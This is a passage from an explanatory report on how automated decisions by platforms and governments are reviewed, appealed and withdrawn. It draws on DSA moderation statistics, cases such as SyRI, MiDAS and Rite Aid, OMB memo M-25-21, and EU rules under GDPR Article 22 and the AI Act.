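Online platforms also have to send the reasons for their decisions to a public database. In the latest 180-day count from the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, 367 platforms reported about 3.8 billion decisions and classed 43 percent of them as fully automated. The figures on complaints and disputes come from the Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

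| Stage | Number | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions by platforms | 3.8 billion | Latest 180 days | 43% fully automated |
| Complaints to platforms | 165 million | About two years to February 2026 | Platforms reversed 30% |
| Out-of-court disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | Over 1,800 | First half of 2025 | Dispute bodies overturned 52% of closed cases |

Reviewing all 21 million decisions a day, at one minute each, would take about 70,000 people. People were involved in the other 57 percent of decisions, but it is unclear how much they saw. For example, a single employee may have approved a rule that then delisted thousands of products.

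A few shops also account for much of the total. *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, an online dashboard built from the database, reports hundreds of millions of product delistings a month from Google Shopping alone. (*Statements of reasons* is the DSA's term for the notices that platforms file.) The total is therefore a poor guide to what happens to people's posts, and the figures may not be entirely reliable either. At a workshop in December 2026, platforms and regulators discussed data quality and inconsistencies between the database and the platforms' own transparency reports, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

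### How few decisions anyone sees again

The share of decisions that users challenge can only be estimated, because the figures in the table cover different periods. Complaints averaged about 41 million per half-year, or 1.1 percent of 3.8 billion decisions. Platforms reported over nine billion decisions in the first half of 2025, according to InfoCom's *Δύο χρόνια Πράξη για τις Ψηφιακές Υπηρεσίες* (2026), a Greek news report on the Commission's figures. With that total, the share is below 0.5 percent.

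Nobody complains about roughly 99 percent of decisions, and nobody reviews them afterward unless the platform includes them in its own quality checks. Because 43 percent of decisions were fully automated, no person looked at roughly 42 percent of all decisions at any stage. Out-of-court review is even rarer, with 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025, or about one for every five million decisions.

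The 30 percent reversal rate can't be applied to the decisions that nobody challenged, for the same reason that the results of appeals couldn't be applied to all of the American insurers' refusals. Many of the unchallenged decisions were no doubt correct, and a shop may not care enough about one delisted lamp to challenge its removal.

Reviewing decisions only when someone complains at least keeps the work manageable. The 165 million complaints come to about 226,000 a day, and at five minutes each, about 3,800 people on duty could handle them. That is a large staff, but the platforms could share the cost.

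The law also requires a person to take part. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), a written question from the European Parliament to the Commission, cites a ban in Article 20(6) on deciding complaints solely by automated means and asks how the Commission enforces it. A platform could nominally comply by having someone click through the software's answers, as Cigna's doctors did.

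On Facebook and Instagram, those reviewers often had little information. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that users could not explain why they were appealing or supply evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Without users' explanations and evidence, review on request loses its main advantage, as it does in South Africa's grant appeals, where new evidence is banned. Meta, which owns both platforms, has promised to let users add text and up to three files to an appeal. The Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* reports that the promise became binding on 30 November 2026 and that Meta has four months to carry it out.

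### Whether TikTok could check every removal

TikTok's figures cover videos, comments and livestreams as well as advertisements and products, so they are closer to what most people mean by content moderation. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU, and software removed 94.1 percent of them without human review (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

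TikTok makes about 541,000 automated removals a day. Checking each for one minute would take 1,800 people on duty, or about 3,000 employees once weekends and holidays are included. Adding them to the current staff would bring TikTok to around 6,700 moderators, not many more than it had in 2024. Five-minute checks would require 15,000 extra employees. TikTok could therefore check every removal briefly if it paid for the extra staff, although a minute may be too short to understand some content, such as a joke in Estonian.

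It is less certain that such a check would reduce mistakes. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that TikTok removed about 112 million items in the second half of 2025, 93.8 percent of them automatically, and later confirmed 97.6 percent of the automated decisions as accurate. If the remaining 2.4 percent were all wrong, software wrongly removed about 2.5 million items. If wrong removals and wrong restorations count equally, reviewers who caught half of those errors would reduce the total number of mistakes only if they wrongly restored fewer than 1.2 percent of the correct removals.

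The DSA requires platforms to publish the error rates of their automated systems, but those rates are hard to interpret without knowing how they were measured. If TikTok counted a removal as correct whenever nobody successfully appealed, the true error rate would be higher than its 97.6 percent figure implies. The figure would be much more useful if people had checked a random sample of decisions without seeing the software's verdict.

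### Disputes outside the platform

Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. It received nine times as many eligible cases in the last month as in the first. To give each case the same attention, it would have needed nine times as many people, unless it became more efficient or had staff to spare.

The centre made most of its decisions without seeing the disputed post or account. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, an article from the German news site Netzpolitik, reports that the centre made over 10,000 decisions but could examine the content in just under 3,000. It disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of those cases. In more than 7,000 others, the platform didn't hand over the content, so the user won by default.

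Marek, a hypothetical baker, sells wedding cakes through Instagram and loses his account after software mistakes a photograph for an advertisement for drugs. Instagram rejects his complaint, so he goes to the Appeals Centre. He will very probably win by default, because Meta supplied the necessary material in fewer than 100 of the more than 4,600 eligible complaints the centre had about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. But the centre's decisions don't bind the platform, so Marek may win and still have no account, and nobody will have looked at the photograph. In the few account cases the centre could examine, it sided with users only about a third of the time, which suggests that some users who won by default had broken the rules.

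Even a review of every removal would miss content that platforms wrongly leave online. When people complained about content that a platform had left up, the centre thought it should have come down in 63 percent of the cases it examined, and in 70 percent of those about hate speech. These are not error rates for the platforms, because people bring such cases when they are unhappy with the result.

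Users of the eleven certified bodies currently pay nothing, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, argue that this arrangement rewards the number of disputes rather than the quality of the decisions. The worry is reasonable, because a body paid per case has a reason to decide quickly. But charging users would discourage people like Marek, and so few platform decisions reach these bodies that a shortage of disputes seems the bigger problem. An external study for the European Commission, summarised in *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, identifies fees as one of five problem areas. The others include whether platforms share case files, tell users that the bodies exist, and carry out the decisions.

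### Reviewing only the doubtful or serious cases

Many trained models give a score that shows how close a case was, so an agency can send the close cases to people and let software decide the rest. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day and gets 20,000 wrong, and 12,000 of those errors are among the 50,000 least certain decisions. Reviewing only those 50,000 would take 833 people, instead of the 16,667 needed to review all million.

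Reviewers do more good among the decisions selected for review because nearly a quarter of those decisions are wrong. If reviewers catch half of the errors and wrongly override 2 percent of the right decisions, they fix 6,000 mistakes and add 760. Only 0.8 percent of the other 950,000 decisions are wrong, so the same reviewers would add more mistakes there than they fixed. This is a strong argument for selective review even if the agency could afford to review everything.

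Its weak point is the 8,000 errors that the system makes with high confidence. TikTok's 2025 figures suggest how many such errors there can be. If its software already passes doubtful cases to moderators, most of the roughly 2.5 million mistaken removals were decisions the software had made with high confidence. Fixed rules usually give no measure of doubt. HMRC's match recorded Orla as abroad for more than 12 weeks, and the result did not mark her case as borderline.

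Another approach is to select cases by how much harm a mistake would do. Arthurs cites guidance from American state insurance regulators that an insurer's controls should match the potential harm to consumers. On a platform, a person might check every account suspension but not every deleted comment. An agency can rank types of decision this way fairly easily, but it often doesn't know which individuals a mistake would harm most. Instagram, for example, may not know that Marek's account, which has 900 followers, brings in most of his income.

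Arthurs also recommends more review after a change to the model or its data, or when complaints or overrides suddenly increase. Under this recommendation, HMRC would have had reason to increase review when it moved the payroll check to the end of the process. A rise in complaints is a less useful trigger because the harm has already begun by then.

### Holding a decision until somebody has looked

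An agency can also delay a decision's effect until someone has reviewed it or the person affected has had time to reply. In 2026, HMRC gave families at least a month to reply before it stopped their child benefit, so those who showed in time that they were entitled lost no income.

Delaying decisions doesn't reduce the number of staff an agency needs if it promises that a person will look at every file, and if it has too few, the wait grows. HMRC's method is cheaper because the family supplies the missing evidence, so staff don't have to search for it. But during the delay, the agency keeps paying some people who aren't entitled. If it flags 100 claimants who each receive £640 a month, and half of them are ineligible, a month's delay costs it £32,000 and protects the other 50 from losing their rent money.

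What happens during a delay matters more than how long it lasts. A claimant keeps her income while an agency's decision to stop a payment is delayed, but a patient waiting for approval goes without treatment, as hospitals in Washington State found when approvals under WISeR took weeks in 2026. On a platform, delaying the removal of a post protects its author but leaves the target of a threat exposed to it. The platform could hide a suspicious post while a moderator checks it, but hiding news about tomorrow's election for two days is almost the same as deleting it.

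### A second model as the checker

The formula for human reviewers also applies when a second model checks the first, even though software can check decisions as fast as they are made and so seems to remove the staffing problem. Suppose the second model catches 80 percent of the first one's 20,000 daily errors and wrongly flags 2 percent of its 980,000 right decisions. If the second model's answer replaces the first's whenever they disagree, it fixes 16,000 mistakes and adds 19,600.

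It would be better to have people review the cases where the two models disagree. There are 35,600 of these a day, which would take about 590 reviewers at five minutes per case, and 45 percent of them contain a real error. Under the DSA, a platform could use a second model to sort complaints this way, but it couldn't let the model reject complaints on its own.

The reviewers never see the errors that both models make. If the two models learned from the same past decisions, the second may catch only 30 percent of the first one's errors, leaving 14,000 errors a day on which the models agree. The covariance term in Ghanem's formula measures this problem. Buying the second model from another company may not help much if both companies trained their models on similar data.

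A second check is more valuable if it uses different evidence from the first. HMRC's payroll check was a simple database match rather than a model, but it cleared more than a third of the families who were entitled to their child benefit, because payroll records don't depend on which airport people used when they returned home.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology still considers how to combine automated and human checks an open question, according to Arthurs's account of its 2026 work on monitoring AI systems. Whatever the answer, an agency that reviews only the cases on which its models disagree should also have people review a random sample of the cases on which they agree. In the example with 4,000 shared errors, a sample of about 720 files would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those errors, and 12 reviewers could read the sample in a day.

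## Whether a running system can be switched off

If a sample audit finds too many wrong decisions, an agency can stop using the system without needing thousands of reviewers. Governments have withdrawn dozens of decision systems, some after a short pilot and some after years of use. Withdrawal is easiest when the software does extra work, such as searching for fraud, and hardest when it has replaced the staff who did the job.

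### Sixty-one cancelled systems

In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab collected 61 cases from Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand in which public bodies had cancelled, paused or banned a system. In 2020 they asked experts and campaigners in different countries for examples. They also searched news reports, official documents and websites.

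| When the public body stopped | Cases |
|---|---|
| During development | 3 |
| After a pilot or test | 9 |
| After the system was in use | 31 |
| Ban or moratorium before any known use | 18 |

Only 31 of the 61 cases involved systems that were fully in use, and some of those systems may just have been paused. Most of the bans covered facial recognition, which police in some of those places may already have tried without announcing it.

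Most cases had several causes. In about half of them, officials or politicians doubted that the system worked. Campaigners had criticised 26 of the systems and journalists 24. The researchers counted legal action in 19 cases, but nine of those were city councils passing bans, so only about ten involved a lawsuit or formal complaint.

The survey can't show what share of their systems governments withdraw, because nobody knows how many systems they were running. The 31 withdrawals would be about 6 percent of 500 systems, but 0.6 percent of 5,000. The researchers also say their list may be incomplete. An agency that quietly drops a tool leaves little for a journalist or campaigner to find, so the search probably overstated how often publicity precedes a withdrawal.

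Eight of the twelve cases that the researchers studied in depth, one of which covered two systems, concerned systems that public bodies had used and then stopped using. By the dates in the study, these nine systems lasted from about two years, in Michigan and Illinois, to eleven years for PredPol, which the Los Angeles police used to predict crime. The median was about four years. It excludes systems that have not been withdrawn, so it is little guide to how long a faulty system typically lasts.

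Counting withdrawals has become somewhat easier since 2020. Most American federal agencies now publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI, under rules from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). But OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires an agency to list a retired use in only one further inventory, so anyone who wants to count withdrawals over a decade has to save every edition.

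### A pilot in Amsterdam

Amsterdam built Smart Check, a model trained on the city's past investigations, to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an account of the project in 2025. An early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants, although the developers had left out nationality. They reweighted the training data, which reduced the gap in tests. In a live pilot in 2023, however, the model was biased against Dutch nationals and women instead, and it was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city dropped it that November.

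Withdrawing this system was about as easy as a withdrawal gets, because caseworkers were still doing the job and a flag led to an investigation rather than a refusal. The city lost roughly half a million euros in development costs but didn't have to rebuild anything.

The German state of Baden-Württemberg also stopped early. Redden and colleagues report that the state commissioned an independent review of PRECOBS, a predictive policing system it was testing, and used the findings when it decided not to adopt the system.

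### A Dutch court ends SyRI

SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined personal records from Dutch government bodies, including tax, benefit and housing data. It searched the records, usually in poor neighbourhoods, for people who fitted a profile of possible fraud and reported them to the authorities for investigation. Civil rights groups and a trade union sued the state. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

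The court objected that the government would not disclose how SyRI's risk model worked, so neither the court nor the people whose data it used could check it. The court didn't need to find that SyRI had flagged the wrong people. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. In South Africa, an appeal has kept the grant checks running since January 2025.

Ending SyRI was practical because no family depended on it for a payment, and investigators could go back to ordinary tips and file checks. But the ruling did little for people SyRI had already flagged. The authorities had not routinely told them they were in a risk report, so they had no obvious decision to challenge.

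The government also still wanted to combine data, and in 2024 parliament passed a law that lets public bodies and some private ones share and analyse personal data in partnerships against crime and fraud. Critics had nicknamed the bill "Super SyRI". The nickname may be unfair, because the law has its own safeguards and purposes, but the judgment did not end the practice of searching linked records for suspects.

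### Michigan's automatic accusations

Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud automatically. From October 2013, its MiDAS system compared claimants' statements with employers' records, using fixed rules. If the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. Failing to answer could lead to a finding of fraud. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take it from wages and tax refunds.

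Like Robodebt, MiDAS sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a period. Redden and colleagues point out that both systems also left people to prove they owed nothing, and kept running for years after reviews and press reports had shown the damage.

In the late summer of 2015, after claimants had begun to sue, the agency stopped letting MiDAS make fraud findings on its own. It later reviewed 22,427 findings that the software had made with no human involvement and found that 93 percent were wrong. It also reviewed about 31,000 findings in which staff had played some part and found that 44 percent were wrong.

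The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the gap doesn't measure exactly what the staff contributed. But a 44 percent error rate is terrible for accusations of fraud. Michigan kept MiDAS as its computer system but gave staff the final decision, which removed the worst feature. The state would still have falsely accused many people unless those staff also had better evidence or more time to look for it.

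Michigan's automatic accusations lasted about two years, and the state had refunded about $21 million by 2017. A class action that began in September 2015 also sought damages, and the state spent years disputing whether the claimants had sued in time and whether they could claim damages. The two sides settled for $20 million in 2022, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the lawsuit began.

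### A penalty system paused in part

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised unemployed people since 2018 for missing appointments and other duties. It records each failure and can suspend the person's benefit automatically until they make contact again. Repeated failures can lead to a reduced or cancelled payment.

In April 2022 parliament changed the law so that officials had to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment. Nobody changed the software to match, so a rule that was lawful when programmers wrote it became unlawful while it was running. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported that the system had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024 without officials considering their circumstances.

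The employment department paused cancellations in July 2024 and later paused the penalties that cut a payment, but automatic suspensions continued. A partial pause is quick to arrange and leaves the rest of the programme working, but it protects people only from the penalties it covers. A suspended payment can make someone late with the rent even if the government restores it the following week.

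### Whether it takes a lawsuit

Fraser and Stardust argue in *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists* (2025) that lawsuits did more than any other form of pressure to expose SyRI, MiDAS and Robodebt and bring about change. Robodebt is strong evidence for this, since tribunal rulings, news reports, an Ombudsman's report and a Senate inquiry all failed to stop it, and it ended when the government faced liability in court.

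Their argument is weaker as a general account of withdrawals. All three systems took money from people or investigated them under doubtful legal authority, which gave lawyers grounds to challenge them. Amsterdam's model ended without a lawsuit, and so did most of the 61 cases in the survey. A system can also perform badly and still be lawful. Terry Carney, the former tribunal member whom Fraser and Stardust interviewed, points out that Australian courts can review whether a government decision was legal but not whether it was a good one.

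Some of the other 19 interviewees also had doubts. David Lindsay, a law professor, noted that litigation comes after the harm has occurred. The Robodebt class action also ended in a settlement, which set no binding precedent for later systems.

### An order to stop anything unsafe

A general rule could avoid the need to challenge each system separately. In April 2025 OMB issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to put minimum safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI and required them to "safely discontinue" any use that did not comply by then.

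A use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, safety, housing, job or benefits. The safeguards include testing before use, a written impact assessment, monitoring for harm, staff training, human oversight, and a timely human review or appeal for the people affected. An independent reviewer within the agency must also examine the impact assessment.

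The deadline followed an earlier one. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the previous administration's memo had required compliance by December 2024.

An agency can avoid the order in several ways. It can return a system to a pilot of limited scale and duration, which exempts it from the minimum safeguards. It can decide that a use isn't high-impact after all. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must give the reasons in writing, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm each year that it is still valid.

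The memo also excludes software that follows only rules written by humans. It would not require a federal agency to stop averaging people's yearly earnings and billing them for debts, as Robodebt did. Nor would it require an agency to stop running a simple database match like the one that cut off Ruth's rent money.

### What happened at the deadline

For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, months late, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares it with the January version. The table gives examples from both articles.

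| Outcome | Examples |
|---|---|
| Ended | A score that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used to predict who might abscond; ICE's résumé screening tool; a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in the water |
| Returned to a pilot | ICE's licence-plate tool, in operation since September 2025 |
| Reclassified as not high-impact | Two Microsoft Copilot tools at the Department of Energy; a records system at the Environmental Protection Agency; a mobile identity tool for travellers |
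| Safeguard waived | Independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory |
| Kept with safeguards unfinished | NASA's one high-impact use; the Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use |

The most consequential system that ended was probably ICE's "Hurricane Score". Since February 2019, it had rated immigrants living in the community while the government processed their cases. Scores ran from one to five and rose with the supposed risk that a person would disappear. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that the score had not helped ICE as intended. If she is right, ICE might have dropped it even without the order.

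The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage, and kept 90. Homeland Security retired three and still had more than 50 in various stages. The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued anything that fell short, but did not name what it had stopped.

Such low numbers could mean most agencies met the requirements in time. That is hard to verify because agencies fill in the inventories themselves. NASA's spokesperson said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory listed monitoring as in progress and the independent review as incomplete.

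Inspectors found similar gaps. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) describes an inspector general's review of five high-impact systems that help the tax service choose which cases to work on. Two had no documented impact assessment. The tax service agreed to finish the assessments by November 2026, seven months after the memo's deadline, although the memo contains no procedure for extending it. MeriTalk's *USDA AI Systems Lack Key Cybersecurity Controls, OIG Finds* reports that another inspector general found officials at the Department of Agriculture had missed the deadline for the minimum safeguards. The department planned to complete its reforms between June and December.

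Law enforcement agencies were also using AI before they had finished the paperwork. In January, FedScoop reported that ICE agents were using Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app, although ICE had not completed its impact assessment. Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn’t keeping up* reports a similar concern about the FBI. Neither Homeland Security nor the Justice Department had published an update when the deadline passed. Homeland Security was then working through a partial government shutdown of more than 50 days, though agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

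### Reclassifying a system instead of stopping it

Reclassification may have kept more systems running than waivers did. Some of it seems reasonable, since a general office assistant such as Copilot is rarely the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But Homeland Security gave no reason for downgrading its identity tool for travellers, and it deleted the safeguard information it had published earlier, so outsiders can't tell whether the tool had passed its tests. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that the tool's entry might be the most troubling one.

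Hiring raises the same question of definition. Under M-25-21, AI is presumed to be high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for screening federal job applicants. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that tools that support the evaluation of applicants probably aren't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). The distinction depends on how much weight officials give the tool's output. If they barely look beyond it, as the British managers did with red-rated candidates, the output of a "supporting" tool can determine most of the decisions.

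Homeland Security has since made it easier to grant exceptions to its own rules. Its revised directive, in force since September 2026, lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on particular uses. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," Bowman said in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* notes that a waiver must comply with the law and with government-wide policy, so M-25-21 still applies. The directive also lets officials require that a use be retired if it violates the directive. The chief AI officer can therefore exempt a system or end it, and Bowman objects that no independent office reviews the choice.

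### What makes withdrawal costly

The workforce is the hardest thing to restore. Suppose an agency has 200 caseworkers who each decide ten benefit applications a day, or 2,000 in total. It introduces software and keeps only 40 caseworkers, for unusual cases. Five years later, a court orders it to stop using the software. The remaining staff can decide 400 applications a day, so the backlog grows by 1,600 a day.

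If the agency needs 120 working days to hire and train 160 replacements, the queue reaches 192,000. With its old staff of 200, the agency can only keep up with new applications. Another 20 caseworkers would reduce the queue by 200 a day and clear it in 960 working days, or about four years. In the first month after the software arrived, the agency could have returned the 160 people to their old work.

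Some American agencies may already lack the staff to take over a system's work if it were switched off. In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency with too few staff to check a system's output is unlikely to have enough to do all of the system's work. New recruits would also lack the experience of the people they replaced, like the temporary staff on HMRC's child benefit campaign.

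An agency can avoid the queue if it has a safe default, such as paying every applicant provisionally and checking later. This would cost money but leave nobody without food. The WISeR contractor in Ohio planned to do something similar until its software was ready. Systems that search for fraud are even simpler to switch off, because the agency can stop searching for a while. This probably helps explain why 44 of the 61 cases in the survey of cancelled systems concerned policing and law or the detection of benefit fraud. South Africa's grant checks are much harder to stop because they also decide whom to pay each month.

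Even a fraud-detection system can be expensive to stop if the budget already includes its savings, as Australia's did with Robodebt. Ministers who withdraw such a system have to replace the money or admit that the savings never existed. Those savings are a poor reason to keep a system that produces false debts, because part of the money belongs to the people it wrongly charged.

A supplier may own the software, the records of how it works, or the format in which it stores the agency's data. M-25-21 advises agencies to keep their rights to government data and to consider contract terms that prevent dependence on one supplier. These terms are easier to arrange before signing than to add later. An agency that depends on a supplier can also lose a system when the supplier chooses to end it. In three of the cases that Redden and colleagues collected, a company's decision to stop offering its product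 contributed to the cancellation. In one of them, Clearview AI stopped selling facial recognition in Canada while privacy regulators were investigating it.

Linked databases spread the work of withdrawal across several organisations. If Ruth's agency sends its fraud markers to the council, the tax office and a housing association, each has to find the markers and reconsider any action it took because of them. Sharing software creates a similar problem. Homeland Security's new directive tells the department to share its custom-built code and models with other agencies, and to publish the code where practicable. That could save money and let outsiders inspect the code. But Bowman warns that another office may use a model for a purpose its original reviewers never considered, and may not notice if the first office then retires it.

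A new system may also repeat the old one's faults, especially if the agency still has the same savings target and too few staff. Redden and colleagues recommend requiring anyone who proposes a system to examine how similar ones have failed and explain publicly how they have dealt with those failures. An agency planning to match income records would then have to explain how it had dealt with the failures in Michigan and Robodebt before it sent the first letter.

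### Deleting the model

Regulators sometimes order a company to destroy a model as well as stop using it. The best-known American example concerns Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition in hundreds of its shops from 2012 to 2020. The software compared customers' faces with images of people the company suspected of shoplifting or other offences, and alerted staff to any match. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the software produced thousands of false matches. Over five days, one image set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops across the country. Staff followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police.

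In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to a settlement that banned it for five years from using facial recognition for security. It also had to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms developed from them, and tell the outside companies that had received them to do the same.

Deletion stops a company from keeping a model built on improperly collected data, which it could otherwise sell or switch back on once a ban on use expired. The threat of losing an expensive model may also make other companies more careful. However, a deletion order is difficult to enforce if developers have used the same images in several models or a supplier has kept a copy. A company with enough lawful data can also train a similar model.

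The order came three years after Rite Aid had stopped using the system, and destroying the images could not undo the harm to shoppers who had been searched in front of other customers or had the police called on them. The order also did not provide compensation. Someone who had lost a job after a false accusation would have needed to bring a separate claim, with evidence of what happened in the shop.

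Deleting a system can make its past errors harder to correct. If Ruth's agency destroyed its matching program and the log of stopped payments, it would no longer know whom to repay. An order to delete a model should require the organisation to keep its list of past decisions and the data behind them, under restricted access, until it has corrected the wrong ones. Investigators may also need a working copy of the trained model to rerun old cases with corrected data and see whose result changes. The agency can stop using the model on new people immediately, but it should keep a copy until that work is finished.

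## Whether the law came too late

Europe has had a general rule on automated decisions since 1995, and courts have ended several systems under laws that don't mention algorithms. Many critics still see long delays as proof that the law can't keep up with decision systems. The order against Rite Aid, for example, came eleven years after the company began using facial recognition in its shops. In the past two years, though, legislators have more often postponed or loosened rules than failed to write them.

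### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the argument its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody knows then which of its effects will matter. Once the harm is obvious, businesses and households have come to depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission on the motor car in the early 1900s, which worried most about the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

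Later writers call the gap between technology and law the "pacing problem". Gary Marchant and his co-editors argued in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011) that technology was speeding up while legislatures, regulators and courts were, if anything, slowing down.

The strongest form of the argument is that an agency can install a decision system in a year, while a new law may take five years to pass and come into force. Meanwhile, the agency lets its caseworkers go, shares the system's output with other offices and counts the savings in its budget. The people affected often don't know that software made the decision, so few complain. When the law applies, the government must either exempt the systems already running or disrupt a service that millions of people rely on. *Ensuring Justice and Non-Discrimination in Automated Decision-Making* (Popescu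 Ljungholm, 2026) adds that European regulators lack the technical training and money to check how complex systems work, so even a timely rule may go unenforced.

This argument combines two claims. The first is that people suffer harm before a rule applies. The second is that governments have lost control, meaning that nobody can still stop the systems or correct their decisions at an acceptable cost. Either can be true without the other. Australian law required the use of actual fortnightly income before Robodebt began, but the scheme still ran for four years. Rite Aid had no specific rule to follow for most of the time it used facial recognition, yet it could have turned the software off at any time.

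Collingridge thought control was still possible. Because forecasts are unreliable, he advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct. An agency would follow his advice by keeping enough caseworkers to take over from its software and a record of everyone the software had refused.

### A rule older than most of the systems

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises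 automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

The GDPR has applied since 2018, but a 1995 directive contained a similar right, and France had passed a version of it in 1978, two years before Collingridge's book. Article 22 covers fixed rules as well as trained models, so if Ruth's agency were in the EU, the article would apply to the simple match that stopped her rent money.

Popescu Ljungholm thinks the article has "built-in escape routes". The contract exception is broad enough to cover much of banking, insurance and employment. The word "solely" may matter even more, because a company can hire someone to approve whatever the software recommends. In principle, this shouldn't avoid the rule. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, cites European guidelines under which a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. When an Austrian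 court recently considered what takes a decision outside the rule, it gave weight to training advisers to make independent assessments, routine scrutiny of results, record-keeping and discussion with the people concerned.

Proving whether an official actually reviewed a case is harder, because a person who receives a refusal can't tell whether the official read the file for ten minutes or clicked a button.

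Popescu Ljungholm also objects that Article 22 lets people contest a decision only after it has been made, and doesn't require organisations to test a system for discrimination before using it. Another part of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before an organisation starts making such decisions on a large scale, but it doesn't prescribe a test for discrimination or require organisations to publish the assessment's result.

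### When a score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice made the rule harder to avoid in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked in 2018 how it had reached the score, SCHUFA gave her a general outline but withheld the weight of each factor. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

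The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency that calculated the score would have no duty to explain it to the borrower, and the lender can't explain a score it didn't calculate.

It remains unclear how strongly a decision must rely on a score before the score counts as deciding the case. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below a certain score, the score determines nearly all of those outcomes, whatever the bank's staff do afterwards. If the bank instead refuses 60 of every 100 after reading their bank statements, the answer is less clear. The same reasoning might cover a company that supplies red, amber and green ratings to employers who barely look at candidates rated red.

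In February 2025 the court ruled on a similar request to the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, after a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. Popescu Ljungholm explains that companies can no longer use trade secrets as a blanket reason to refuse an explanation. They must describe the procedure and principles they actually applied, in a form the person can understand.

### What the AI Act adds

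The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, including many used for recruitment, credit and public benefits. Article 14 requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Other provisions require the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

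Article 86 covers most kinds of high-risk system. It gives people a right to an explanation of a decision that relied on such a system and seriously affected them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 applies even if a human took a real part in the decision.

Both articles leave out some of the systems that have done the most damage. The act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so neither article would help someone like Daniel, whose debt came from dividing his yearly income by 26. The list of high-risk systems also exempts those used to detect financial fraud. De Bellis, in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, reads this exemption as covering a tax authority's fraud algorithm, whose targets would then have no right to an explanation under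 Article 86.

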